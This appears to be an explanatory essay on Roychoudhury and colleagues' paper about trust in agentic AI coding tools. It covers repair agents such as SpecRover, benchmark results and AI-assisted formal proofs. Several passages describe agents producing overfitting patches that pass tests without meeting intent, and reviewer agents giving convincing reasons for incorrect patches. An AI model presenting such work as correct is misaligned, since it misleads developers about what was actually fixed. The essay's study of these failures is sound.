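# Abhik Roychoudhury on AI software engineers and programming with trust

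## The paper and its central argument

*Agentic AI Software Engineers: Programming with Trust* (2026) is an opinion article about AI systems that write and repair software with little human help. Its authors are Abhik Roychoudhury of the National University of Singapore (NUS), Corina Păsăreanu of NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon University, Michael Pradel, then at the University of Stuttgart, and Baishakhi Ray of Columbia University. They argue that AI can take over much of a developer's work only if developers have good reason to trust the code, and that the language models behind today's coding tools cannot provide that reason on their own. They propose combining the models with older techniques for checking software, such as testing and mathematical proof. They use "programming with trust" to mean making justified confidence in code, much of it generated, a central concern of programming.

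### Roychoudhury and his tie to SonarSource

Roychoudhury works on automated program repair, which aims to build software that fixes faults in other software. A profile by NUS Computing (2026) traces this work to his doctoral thesis on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers intended. When he accepted an award in May 2023 for a 2013 paper on program repair, other researchers at the conference kept asking him whether language models had made program analysis obsolete. He thought instead that models would write code and that analysis tools around them would make that code more trustworthy and cheaper to produce. His students began building such a system, AutoCodeRover, later that year, and he founded a company with members of the team. SonarSource, which sells tools for checking the quality and security of code, bought the company in February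 2025. He now advises SonarSource while remaining a full-time professor.

The sale and the paper became public on the same day. According to talk slides by Roychoudhury (2026), in *Agentic AI for Software*, the sale was announced at 9 a.m. US Eastern time on 19 February 2025. The four authors submitted their preprint about half an hour later. On its announcement page, Sonar (2025) describes its business as "the trust and verification layer for AI code". This is close to what the paper argues software projects need, so Roychoudhury has a commercial interest in the thesis. He discloses the advisory role under his name in a solo essay of August 2025, Roychoudhury (2025), in *Agentic AI for Software*. Since 2023, he has also been an associate editor of the magazine that published the article, according to NUS's *University Awards* page.

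Roychoudhury held this view before the sale, though. The website of his research group, NUS TSS, lists an earlier project on building trustworthy systems out of untrusted components, and his work on inferring what a program should do goes back more than a decade. His commercial interest is a good reason to examine the evidence for his own tools closely, but it is a poor explanation for his view.

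### From preprint to magazine article

Four weeks before the preprint appeared, Roychoudhury and Păsăreanu helped run a four-day meeting of 28 researchers in Japan. Pradel attended, and the paper acknowledges the meeting. The organisers' report in *Trusted Automated Programming* (Păsăreanu, Roychoudhury and Singla, 2025) lists the questions they put to the participants, including what evidence a software project should require before it accepts code from a language model. The organisers noted that some niche industries had long generated code from formal models of a system, but that nobody had made wide use of code generated from ordinary language.

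The five-page first version of the paper was titled "AI Software Engineer: Programming with Trust". The title had gained the word "Agentic" by February 2026, when Aleti, Ray and colleagues (2026) cited it that way in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*. Ray is an author of both works. The final version appeared in the May 2026 issue of *Communications of the ACM* (volume 69, number 5), the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The added word fits because the paper's argument depends on agents doing things that a model alone cannot.

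The magazine version divides the factors behind trust into technical and human ones. The technical factors include correctness, security, performance, maintainability and compliance with rules. The human factors include explanation, collaboration, familiarity, and the danger that people will rely on an agent too much. Ray and Roychoudhury (2026) reproduced this division in *Agentic AI SE*, their slides for an event in June.

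### Models, agents, issues and patches

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a vast body of text, including program code, to continue the text it is given. Early coding assistants used LLMs to continue code. GitHub Copilot, for example, suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types.

The paper describes an LLM agent as having three features: a language model as its back end, the use of tools, and autonomy. The tools may search a project's files, run the program or execute its tests, and the model decides which to call and in what order. At the meeting in Japan, Pradel observed that most earlier systems had instead led the model through a fixed sequence of steps and given it a fixed set of information. The paper uses "AI software engineer" to mean an agent that takes on a developer's tasks inside a whole software project. Aleti and colleagues would reserve the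 name for agents that also share in work beyond code, such as settling requirements with a team.

Developers often receive tasks as issues, which are written requests to fix or improve something, usually in ordinary language. Roychoudhury's slides describe an engineer who finds many issues waiting each morning and spends more of the day improving existing programs than writing new ones. The engineer responds to an issue with a patch, a proposed change to the code.

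The slides illustrate the remaining terms with a small program that takes the lengths of three sides and names the type of triangle. A test pairs an input with the right answer, such as sides of 3, 2 and 2 with "isosceles". The faulty program passes four of its six tests and fails on 3, 2, 2 and on 2, 3, 4. A specification states what the program is meant to do. It can be a sentence that covers every triangle ("isosceles triangles have two equal sides"), a set of tests, which here covers only six, or a formula in logic.

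Program analysis is automatic reasoning about a program's structure or behaviour, rather than reading it as plain text. In the triangle example, the analysis uses the tests to infer that the faulty condition should be true for sides 2, 2, 3 in any order and false for 2, 3, 4. The repair tool then searches for an expression that meets these requirements and finds one that checks whether any two sides are equal.

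Developers rarely write full specifications because doing so is slow and difficult, but without one it is hard to define what "correct" means. Most of Roychoudhury's research has addressed this lack of specifications.

### From scale to trust

The argument begins with how large programs have become. Early programs in high-level languages had a few lines, and the largest now have hundreds of millions. The authors write that there has therefore been steady interest in software engineering, for fifty years, in "programming in the large", which means building and maintaining systems too big for one person to understand. Code generation makes large amounts of code easy to produce, so the remaining question is whether to accept that code.

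They describe programming as turning into the assembly of code from several sources, some of which may not deserve trust. Developers have faced a version of this problem for years, since almost every project uses libraries written by strangers. Generated code increases both the amount of such code and the variety of its sources. In his solo essay, Roychoudhury adds that even when an agent's own output is sound, combining it with older human-written code can produce subtle errors and vulnerabilities.

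The authors then claim that language models alone cannot establish enough trust, which could mean two things. First, it may mean that models make too many errors. Aleti and colleagues cite research in which models hallucinated, misunderstood security flaws and wrote programs that were grammatical but wrong. On this reading, the claim weakens whenever models improve, and findings about 2024 models are a poor guide to those of late 2026.

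It may also be a claim about evidence. If a model is right 99 times in 100, the one wrong patch looks much like the others, and the developer needs some way to identify it. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) argues that AI-generated code is not always worse than human code, but that its failures can be hard to detect when the code is fluent and idiomatic. Better models make this problem less frequent but do not remove it, and the paper's case is stronger if it rests on the difficulty of detecting failures.

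Agents matter because they can run the program, call an analysis tool and attach the results to a patch as evidence, while a model on its own returns only text. At the meeting in Japan, Jooyong Yi of the Korean university UNIST said that most tools that automatically repair security flaws offer little or no evidence that the patch is right, so maintainers may delay using it or avoid it. By June 2026 Ray and Roychoudhury were recommending a "convergence of evidence" from testing, formal proof, AI-based review and static analysis, which examines code without running it. They also preferred an agent that declines a task to one that invents an answer.

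Test results and proofs provide evidence beyond a model's own assurances, because a confident explanation does not change a failed test. But a tool can only check code against some statement of what the code should do. If the agent misreads the issue and the tests or specification repeat the misreading, the patch will pass the checks and still be wrong.

Roychoudhury places his argument in a longer history, starting with the first "Hello World" program, which Brian Kernighan wrote in the language B in 1972–73. He counts only two major shifts since then in both the technology and the business of software. One came in the late 1990s, when the internet allowed companies such as Salesforce to deliver software as a service instead of installing it on customers' machines. The other is the arrival in 2025 of AI agents, which automate much of the engineering itself. He writes that, perhaps for the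 first time since "Hello World", the central issue is trust instead of scale.

This oversimplifies the history. Păsăreanu and colleagues' report on the meeting describes decades of work on formal specification, testing and analysis meant to make software trustworthy. The essay's most prominent example of software failure, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, came from human-written code. Roychoudhury also puts the turning point earlier in his later slides, noting that verification was already growing in importance in 2022, when Copilot brought generated code into ordinary projects. But agents have increased the amount of code that arrives without a human author who understands it, and that is enough to support the argument.

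The strength of the claim varies between texts. The preprint's abstract asks whether the focus of programming will shift from scale to trust. In the abstract of his June 2025 keynote, *AutoCodeRover*, Roychoudhury suggested that agents "may be shifting the balance" towards trust and security. In the August essay, trust replaces scale. *Agentic AI Software Engineers*, in its published opening, predicts an emphasis on both, with trust growing in importance. The published wording is the easiest to defend, since agents also make programs larger and faster to grow, and the old problems of size remain.

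### Blame, reputation and the demand for greater trust

Most developers already depend on code they did not write and have not read closely. The paper argues that people extend this trust more readily to human authors for social reasons, because they can question them, blame them when things go wrong, and judge them by reputation. It also argues that AI software engineers need as much trust as human practice has established, or even more.

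Survey evidence partly supports the explanation. In *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), Khati and colleagues found that 40% of participants distinguished between reviewing generated code and reviewing human code. The share was 25% for generated tests and for repairs. Participants tended to give humans more credit by default, unless the person had a reputation for errors. Reputation therefore matters, mainly as a reason to withdraw trust. But most participants drew no distinction, which counts against any claim that people generally treat human and generated work very differently.

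*The Case for Vibe Modeling* (2026) reports why respondents distrusted several ways of using a language model to describe a software system's design before changing or generating code. For updating an existing system, five respondents chose the model's inability to take responsibility for mistakes as a reason, six chose misleading or fabricated information, and six chose explanations that sound convincing but are incorrect. For designing a new system, responsibility was not among the five most common reasons. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that people worry about being misled at least as much as about having nobody to blame.

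The three social supports also exist, at least in part, for AI. Anyone can question an agent and get an answer, but according to *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, assistants often explain what their code does without explaining why that solution suits the project. Ray and Roychoudhury also ask whether agents' explanations are trustworthy. A model can have something like a reputation too. One measure in *Mapping the Trust Terrain* is how much correctly working code a model produces over time with little need for modification. This amounts to a track record, though a new version of the model may not match it.

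The programmer Simon Willison argues that a computer can never be accountable and that the human who works with a coding agent has to be. On that view, the person who submits a generated patch is responsible for it, much as a senior engineer is responsible for a junior's work. This weakens the claim that nobody is accountable for AI-generated code. It also gives the person submitting the patch a strong reason to want evidence, which the paper proposes to supply.

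Aleti and colleagues distinguish trust, a person's decision to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, the properties that justify that decision. The prospect of blame may make an author more careful, and a good reputation is some evidence of skill, but neither shows that a particular patch is correct. A team that can no longer rely on blame and reputation needs more direct evidence about the code to be as confident as before. This is a reason to check AI code more in order to trust it equally, but it does not establish that AI code should meet a higher standard than human code.

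Justifying a higher standard requires another premise, and the most plausible one is volume. If a team accepts three times as many changes as before and the same share are faulty, it ships three times as many faults. To keep the number of faults the same, it would have to cut the faulty share to a third of what it was. Reviewers can't realistically read every change more carefully. NUS Computing reports that Roychoudhury considers the growing load of AI code on human reviewers unsustainable without better automated tools, and Aleti and colleagues expect human attention to become the limiting factor if people must verify everything by hand.

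The case for requiring greater trust is therefore good when agents multiply the amount of code or when a failure would do serious harm. For a small patch that a developer reads and understands, equal trust is enough. Păsăreanu and colleagues had listed an open question for their January meeting about whether acceptance criteria were likely to be stricter for generated code.

### Four proposed sources of trust

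The paper proposes four sources of trust. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Inferred specifications state what the code should do, and an agent works them out from the issue, the existing program and its documentation. Proofs show mathematically that the code meets a specification for every input the specification covers. Guardrails are checks around the model meant to block unsafe requests and insecure code.

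## Tests and inferred specifications

Tests and inferred specifications both depend on knowing what the code should do. In his solo essay, Roychoudhury calls deciphering and clarifying developers' intent the core difficulty of software engineering. An issue usually describes how a whole system should behave, but an engineer resolves it by changing particular functions and needs to know what each should do. In *Agentic AI Software Engineer*, Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) accept that a detailed prompt can often capture the purpose of a large system, but argue that the intent of its individual functions is missing.

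### Repair from tests, and overfitting

Before language models, repair tools took a faulty program and a set of tests and searched for a change that made every test pass. Roychoudhury's group worked on semantic program repair, which first infers what the faulty part should compute. It relies on symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols in place of some values to find out what those values must be.

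In the triangle example, let f(a, b, c) be the condition that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. The tests for an invalid and an equilateral triangle put no requirement on f. The other four tests give this constraint:

f(2,2,3) = true, f(2,3,2) = true, f(3,2,2) = true, f(2,3,4) = false

A condition such as "a == b or b != c" would meet the first two requirements and break the last two, as the faulty program does. The tool's repair, "a == b or b == c or c == a", meets all four.

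The shorter expression "c < 4" also satisfies the constraint and passes all six tests, but it labels sides 4, 3, 2 as isosceles and sides 5, 5, 4 as scalene. A patch like this, which passes the available tests but does not do what the developer intended, is called an overfitting patch. Adding a test for 4, 3, 2 would rule it out, though another wrong expression might still pass all the tests. Roychoudhury concludes in his essay that a tool should generalise from the tests to the intended behaviour. Because right and wrong expressions can both satisfy the constraint, the tool also needs a reason to prefer one, such as the fact that the order of the sides should not matter.

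These methods need tests, and many issues come without a test that exposes the problem. *SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024) adds that symbolic methods were hard for developers to adopt. In his 2026 slides, Roychoudhury presents his newer agents as the same process with different parts. An issue replaces the tests, an LLM agent replaces symbolic execution, and a language model writes the code. The output is a patch with an explanation.

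### Generating tests with their expected outputs

Roychoudhury and colleagues propose that an AI software engineer write tests alongside its code, deriving both the inputs and the expected outputs from the written description of the task. The expected outputs are the difficult part. A tool can easily produce thousands of inputs, but if it copies the expected outputs from the existing program, it will treat that program's bugs as correct. For the faulty triangle program, it would record "scalene" as the right answer for 3, 2, 2.

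The agent then runs the tests on its patch. If a test fails, either the test or the patch is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. If the test passes, that is weak evidence that the patch is correct when the same model wrote both, since both may rest on the same misreading of the issue. The four authors would also check the expected outputs against inferred specifications, which helps only if the model did not make the same mistake when inferring them.

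Recent work provides good evidence that such tests can find real bugs. In *PatchGuru*, Le-Cong, Le and colleagues (2026), including Pradel, used a language model to turn the written descriptions of 400 code changes into executable checks. One change was meant to let Marshmallow, a Python library for validating data, accept addresses of local files. The first check used an address beginning "file://" and passed. The tool then tried "FILE://", which the new code wrongly rejected.

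Across the 400 changes, PatchGuru gave 39 warnings, of which 24 were correct and 15 were false alarms. The correct warnings identified 12 previously unknown bugs that code review and the projects' own tests had missed, and developers have since fixed 11 of them. The tool handles only changes to a single function, and a change that triggers no warning may still be wrong.

### How AutoCodeRover searches for intent

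AutoCodeRover looks for intent in the structure of the program. It turns the code into an abstract syntax tree, which represents a program as nested classes, methods and statements. The model can then use commands such as "find this class" or "find this method in this class". Roychoudhury's slides write the search as a loop, where U is the model's understanding of the issue:

Context(i) = Search(U(i−1))

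U(i) = Analysis(U(i−1), Context(i))

The agent's initial understanding, U(0), comes from the issue alone. In each round, the agent uses its current understanding to retrieve relevant code, then revises that understanding based on what it finds.

Roychoudhury and three colleagues illustrated this in 2024 with a request to Django, a framework for building websites. A user wanted ModelChoiceField, a form field for picking from a list, to include the rejected value in its error message. The agent searched for the class and got back the names of its methods without their full code, which kept the text short. It had expected a method named "clean" but found none, so it retrieved "validate" and "to_python" instead. It chose to change "to_python", which raised the error without the value, because "validate" only called a parent class.

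The search also found a similar class that already included the rejected value in its message, and the agent copied the idea. This illustrates Roychoudhury's point that program structure captures intent, because the existing code showed how the project handled the same need elsewhere. Such code is still indirect evidence, since it can be wrong or serve a different purpose.

### SpecRover's steps

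SpecRover, the successor to AutoCodeRover, writes the inferred intent down. Ruan and colleagues illustrate it with an issue labelled scikit-learn-15535, from a Python library for machine learning. A function that compares two groupings of data crashed when the labels were letters stored in a general-purpose array. An earlier version had accepted the same input. SpecRover works through an issue as follows:

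1. A reproducer agent writes a test that triggers the reported fault.
2. A search agent uses AutoCodeRover's commands to find the code responsible. Here it found "check_array", a method that tried to turn the letters into numbers.
3. The search agent summarises what each function it reads should do, given the issue. Its summary for "check_array" was that the method should skip the conversion for non-numeric text and carry on with its other checks.
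4. A patching agent changes the code to fit the summary. Its first patch handled the error from one conversion and missed a second conversion later in the method.
5. A reviewer agent runs the test on the original and the patched program, and compares the results with the issue. It rejected the first patch and explained that the later conversion still failed. The patching agent then fixed both.
6. The project's existing tests, known as regression tests, show whether an approved patch has broken anything else. If some fail, SpecRover tries again, up to three times.
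7. If several candidates remain, a selection agent chooses the one that best addresses the issue and gives a reason. This step exists because a correct patch sometimes has to change behaviour that the old tests expect.

The reviewer agent checks the test as well as the patch. In an issue from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the generated test compared an object with text, so every possible patch would have failed. The reviewer rejected the test and approved the correct patch.

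### What the 2024 results showed

Ruan and colleagues evaluated SpecRover on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its patch passes tests that the developers wrote for their own fix. SpecRover resolved 19.31% of the full set and 31% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue subset. These were the best results among the open-source agents in the comparison, but later agents have scored much higher.

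To check for overfitting, they compared the 93 successful patches on Lite with the developers' own and found that 56 were equivalent in behaviour. Counting only those, the success rate falls from 31% to just under 19%. The standard is strict, and 29 of the other 37 patches did change the right methods. The share was similar for AutoCodeRover, where 51 of 78 patches were equivalent. Some of its patches fixed only the case that the issue mentioned, while the developer had also fixed similar cases. An issue, like a set of tests, can therefore be an incomplete specification.

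SpecRover's failures give mixed support to the claim that intent is the core difficulty. Of the 207 Lite issues it did not resolve, 107 had descriptions that human annotators had labelled ambiguous. This fits Roychoudhury's view, but it limits what his method can achieve, since an agent cannot reliably infer a requirement that neither the issue nor the code contains. Among the 100 issues with clear descriptions, SpecRover more often changed the wrong place (61 cases) than wrote the wrong change (39 cases).

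Wang and Huang (2026), in *Project Prometheus*, measured how much a correct specification could help. An agent working without one fixed 520 of 680 known bugs in Java projects. For the other 160, a second model wrote a specification as concrete scenarios, each with a starting state, an event and an expected result. The first agent then fixed 119 of these bugs. But Wang and Huang kept only specifications that failed on the faulty code and passed on the developer's corrected code, which does not yet exist for a new bug, so they rightly describe the result as an upper bound. It suggests that a correct specification is very valuable, but does not show how often an agent can infer one unaided.

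### Why Roychoudhury values precision

A raw success rate measures how many issues an agent resolves, but not how much work its failures create for the user. In his slides, Roychoudhury asks whether a tool that succeeds 20% of the time leaves its user to examine and reject the wrong patches in the other 80% of cases. He would send developers a patch only if the reviewer agent has accepted it, to improve the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the ratio of correct to incorrect patches that a developer sees.

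The reviewer's precision as a filter is the share of accepted patches that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct patches that it accepts. Ruan and colleagues measured both on the 119 Lite issues for which SpecRover produced a reproducer test. They counted a patch as accepted only if the reviewer judged both the patch and the test to be correct.

| Reviewer's decision | Correct patch | Incorrect patch | Total |
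|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 26 | 26 | 52 |
| Not accepted | 16 | 51 | 67 |
| Total | 42 | 77 | 119 |

Precision was 50% (26 of 52), and recall was 61.9% (26 of 42). Ruan and colleagues compared the 50% with other agents' success rates on all 300 issues and found it more than 1.8 times the next best. That comparison overstates the reviewer's benefit, because the 50% covers only a selected group of issues. The fair baseline is the 35% of these patches (42 of 119) that were correct before review.

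Review therefore raised the share of correct patches from 35% to 50%. It removed 51 of the 77 incorrect patches, but also 16 of the 42 correct ones. This is an improvement, but a developer would still have had to check every accepted patch. The true share may also be lower than 50%. If "correct" here means passing the benchmark's tests, as the comparison with other agents implies, some of the 26 accepted patches counted as correct probably overfit those tests.

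The argument for putting precision first is that withholding a correct patch leaves the developer no worse off than without the agent, while a wrong patch takes time to review and may end up in the product. Ray and Roychoudhury list "Agent precision is more important than recall" among the points from a discussion in Singapore in January 2026. The argument is convincing when agents work unprompted on a long list of issues, but weaker when a developer has asked for a fix and can quickly test a poor first attempt.

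### Do agents need program analysis?

Roychoudhury argues that an agent should work on representations of the program, such as the syntax tree, and use program analysis to infer intent. He considers the general tools of a human engineer, such as a web browser or a command shell, insufficient on their own.

The early evidence for this was thin. SWE-agent, released at about the same time as AutoCodeRover, moved through files with shell commands and used no program analysis, yet the two nearly tied when both used GPT-4. AutoCodeRover was much cheaper, at $0.43 per Lite issue against $2.51, though Ruan and colleagues later put SWE-agent's cost at $1.67. According to the 2025 preprint, AutoCodeRover also beat Devin, a commercial agent, largely because of its attention to intent. But on the issues that both attempted, Devin resolved 13.86%, while AutoCodeRover resolved 12.63% with one attempt per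 issue and 18.77% with three.

AutoCodeRover improved from 19% to 22% on Lite when it received a list of suspicious methods that an analysis tool had produced by comparing passing and failing tests. But in that experiment the agent could also run the developers' tests on its patches and try again, so the gain may have come from the retries.

SpecRover's gain over AutoCodeRover is also hard to interpret because SpecRover used a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A better comparison is with OpenDevin, an agent that used the same model and could run any shell command or Python code. SpecRover resolved 31% of Lite and OpenDevin 26%. This favours Roychoudhury's approach, although SpecRover's reviewing and retrying may explain the difference as well as its use of program structure does.

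SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, consists of 500 issues that human annotators checked for clarity. The SWE-bench team compares models on it with mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop that gives the model a shell and no other tools. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 resolved 97% of the issues with this agent by September 2026. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores can hardly rise further. The result shows that a strong model can do very well on this kind of task without a special tool for program analysis. It is not evidence that agents can resolve nearly any issue, because Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

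SonarSource has moved in the same direction with its research agent, the Sonar Foundation Agent. The former AutoCodeRover team built it with a shell, a file editor and AutoCodeRover's syntax-tree search (Ruan, 2025, *Introducing Sonar Foundation Agent*). Replacing the old two-stage workflow with a freer one raised the score on Verified from about 58% to 70% with the same model. Ruan explains that the models of early 2024 lost track of long inputs and needed fixed stages, while newer models do better with more freedom. Extended thinking and a less prescriptive prompt then raised the score to 75%. Sonar (2026) later reported 79.2% with Claude Opus 4.5.

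Vals AI tested the same two Claude models with a shell alone, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Benchmark | Agent with syntax-tree search | Agent without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SWE-bench, full | AutoCodeRover, 12.42% | SWE-agent, 12.47% |
| GPT-4 | SWE-bench Lite | AutoCodeRover, 19% | SWE-agent, 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Lite | SpecRover, 31% | OpenDevin, 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | Sonar Foundation Agent, 75% | mini-SWE-agent, 70% |
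| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | Sonar Foundation Agent, 79.2% | mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% |

The agents also differ in their prompts, editing tools and spending, so the gaps of about three to five points in the recent rows can't be attributed to syntax-tree search alone. Better models made a much larger difference. With only a shell, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 5 scored 97%. Agents therefore no longer need built-in program analysis to resolve issues. An agent with a shell can still run the project's tests or call an installed analysis tool, so these results are not evidence against using tests or analysis to check a patch.

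Roychoudhury's stronger reply is that giving an agent less freedom earns it more trust. He and his co-authors argue this in a 2026 paper on the SonarQube Remediation Agent, a commercial SonarSource product that fixes problems found by the company's static analyser. The agent takes meaningful steps, such as searching for code in a class, and cannot type arbitrary commands. The analyser also scans each patch again, which is a clear test of whether the reported problem is gone. This is an easier case than an ordinary issue, because the analyser's rule already defines what counts as a fix. The paper supports the claim about trust with the product's deployment and a client's favourable comments, but does not compare the product with an agent that has unrestricted terminal access.

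He also argues that inferred intent yields explanations, which he regards as the main benefit of working on program representations. One SpecRover patch altered 51 lines of pytest, a testing tool, mostly by changing their indentation. According to the reviewer agent's explanation, the patch moved one calculation out of a branch where an unrelated option could disable it. This explanation is much quicker to grasp than the patch. Ruan and colleagues also compared SpecRover's function summaries with the titles developers gave their own fixes. The summary and title expressed similar intent in 72 of 101 cases, though the sample included only issues where SpecRover had found the right methods.

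However, explanations no longer set these agents apart, because all agents now provide them, according to Ray and Roychoudhury's June 2026 slides. An explanation also doesn't show that a patch is correct. SpecRover's reviewer gives reasons for its decisions, so the 26 incorrect patches it accepted also came with reasons to think they were correct.

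## Proofs and security checks for generated code

Roychoudhury and colleagues argue that proofs justify more trust than testing alone, because tests cover only chosen inputs. They propose that a language model write a program in a language such as Dafny, Verus or F*, together with the statements needed to prove it correct. The tools for these languages then check the proof automatically.

Most software projects don't use formal verification because it takes too much work. Tu, Zhao and colleagues report in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2026) that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 22 person-years. The proofs for CompCert, a C compiler, took six person-years and were eight times as long as the compiler itself. Tu and colleagues expect AI models to take over much of this work.

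### Proving one small function

The usual method is deductive verification, which turns a program and its specification into logical statements and proves them. The function below finds the largest number, m, in a list a. The lines marked "requires", "ensures" and "invariant" are for the proof, and the rest is ordinary code.

```
largest(a):
    requires   length(a) > 0
    ensures    no element of a is greater than m
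    ensures    m is an element of a

    m = a[0]
    i = 1
    while i < length(a):
        invariant  1 <= i <= length(a)
        invariant  m is the largest of the first i elements
        if a[i] > m:  m = a[i]
        i = i + 1
    return m
```

The "requires" line is a precondition, which must hold before the function starts. The "ensures" lines are postconditions, which must hold when it returns. A loop invariant is a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. The proof needs one because the list can have any length, and no tool could check every possible number of passes one by one.

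From these lines a verifier produces proof obligations, the logical statements that together imply that the function is correct:

1. The invariant is true at the start. At that point i is 1 and m is a[0], which is the largest of one element. The precondition guarantees that a[0] exists.
2. Each pass keeps the invariant true. Suppose m is the largest of the first i elements. If a[i] is greater, the code copies it into m, and otherwise m stays the same. Either way, m is now the largest of the first i + 1 elements.
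3. The invariant implies the postconditions at the end. The loop stops when i equals the length of the list, so m is the largest element of the whole list.
4. The loop does stop, because length(a) − i falls by one in each pass.

An automatic solver can settle simple obligations like these. Harder ones need a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq). A person or an agent proposes the steps of a formal proof, and Rocq's kernel, its small trusted core, rejects any proof that breaks the rules of its logic.

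### AutoRocq and LemmaNet

In his August 2025 essay, Roychoudhury described agents that would improve a proof through repeated exchanges with a theorem prover, and called this "an attractive future direction". His group posted such an agent, AutoRocq, that November.

AutoRocq starts from an obligation that the tool Frama-C has extracted from a C program. Before each step, the agent decides whether it has enough information to continue. If not, it searches Rocq's libraries for useful lemmas, which are statements already proved. It then proposes a step. If Rocq rejects the step, the agent uses the error message to revise it, and if the same error persists, it searches for more information. It keeps its successful proofs as examples for later ones.

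One proof obligation reduced to showing that a whole number between −9 and 10 whose square is at least 100 must be 10. AutoRocq made 59 attempts at individual steps, 48 of which failed, and finished the proof in under three minutes, compared with 20 minutes for a human expert.

Using GPT-4.1, AutoRocq proved 48.0% of 1,717 mathematical lemmas and 30.9% of 641 lemmas drawn from C programs. The best earlier tools proved 41.6% and about 28%, respectively. On 60 lemmas about Linux kernel code, AutoRocq proved 12, while the five earlier tools each proved between 2 and 10. AutoRocq's search for lemmas mattered most. When Tu and colleagues removed it, success on a sample of 70 program lemmas fell from 44% to 30%.

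These figures count individual lemmas, so a program with five obligations is still unverified if the agent proves only four. A language model had generated the loop invariants, which the researchers tested but did not prove. A wrong invariant cannot lead to a false proof, because the invariant itself becomes an obligation, but it can create an obligation that is impossible to prove. Some of AutoRocq's failures may therefore be due to wrong invariants.

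The group's next agent, LemmaNet (March 2026), generates helper lemmas, intermediate results that make a proof easier. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification*, illustrate it with hex2bin, a Linux function that converts hexadecimal text into bytes. Each pass of its loop reads two characters and moves a pointer, src, forward by two. One invariant is that src never points before its starting position, osrc.

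A person can see at once why this is true, but Frama-C turns it into a formula of nearly thirty lines about memory addresses, number ranges and overflow. LemmaNet therefore asks a language model to read the source code and restate the obligation plainly:

if osrc ≤ src, then osrc ≤ src + 2

The model compares this with Frama-C's formula and writes two helper lemmas to connect them: if two addresses are in order, they belong to the same block of memory, and moving the later address forward within that block keeps them in order. With these lemmas, the proof of the long formula takes only a few lines. Rocq checks the lemmas too, and the final proof is of Frama-C's formula, so a mistake in the plain version cannot lead to a false result. If a lemma does not fit during the proof, the agent adapts it using Rocq's error messages.

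Zhao and colleagues tested LemmaNet and two earlier agents, AutoRocq and Copra, on 941 proof obligations, using GPT-5.2 for all three. LemmaNet proved 364 (38.7%), AutoRocq 287 and Copra 240. The reported gains of 26.8% over AutoRocq and 51.7% over Copra are relative increases in the number of obligations proved. LemmaNet's success rate was about 8 percentage points higher than AutoRocq's and 13 points higher than Copra's. It proved only 66 of the 300 obligations from larger programs.

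Of the 78 obligations that only LemmaNet could prove, 69 relied on the helper lemmas. But a better model helped about as much. On the 641 program lemmas from the earlier study, AutoRocq proved 198 with GPT-4.1 and 247 with GPT-5.2, and LemmaNet raised the total to 298.

### What later proof agents achieved

General coding agents have since done very well with little specialized tooling. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026), Kan, Kan and Ertel gave Claude Code whole lemmas to prove and let it choose its own approach. Their system, Aria, passed Rocq's errors back to it and allowed up to thirty attempts per lemma. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Iris's human-written proofs are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

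*RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), an October study, offers better evidence against memorisation. Its specialised Rocq agent succeeded in 93.3% of attempts on 100 theorems from a project published after the release of the model it used. On 100 theorems from older projects, RAIN succeeded in 92.7% of attempts with GPT-5.4, compared with 94.7% for the general agent Codex. RAIN's main advantage was lower cost. Most of these older theorems have short human proofs, so the results cannot be compared directly with LemmaNet's.

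The verification of xv6 is the most impressive result because it covers a whole operating system. xv6 is a small Unix-like system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich first reported the work in September in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). They used many Claude Code agents in parallel, and the project took 102 days. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each line of xv6.

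Their main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of several listed errors. This holds however the processor cores interleave their work, and even if the power fails and the machine restarts. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will print anything, but running xv6 shows that it does. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. In one, creating too many links to a file overflowed a counter, and deleting a link could then crash the system.

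In 2025, Roychoudhury expected agents to work with theorem provers. They soon did, and on a larger scale than in his own group's results. In his essay, he also expected agents to use a program's structure to organise its proof, but the evidence for this is mixed. Aria and Codex did well without special tools for it, much as agents with only a shell came to do well at resolving issues. Zhao and colleagues did not compare LemmaNet with a general coding agent, so it is unclear how much LemmaNet's extra components would still add.

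The xv6 project also supports the idea. The agents first tried to prove facts about the file system in terms of raw disk blocks, but their specifications became too long and fragile to finish. They completed the proofs after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them reason about files and directories instead. Organising the proof around the program's structure was essential, but people had to supply that organisation.

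### Using AI to check AI-generated code

Roychoudhury wants agents to help check the growing volume of generated code, and he proposes a loop for this in his 2026 slides. When a coding agent changes the program, a validation agent infers what the change should do and writes it in ordinary language, as a formal contract or as a symbolic constraint. The validation agent then decides whether to call an agent that runs tests or one that attempts a proof. If either finds a failure, the failure goes back to the coding agent for repair.

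Suppose the coding agent had written "m = 0" instead of "m = a[0]" in the function above. The testing agent could give the list −3, −5 as a counterexample, since the function would return 0. The proving agent would be unable to prove the first obligation, because 0 need not be an element of the list.

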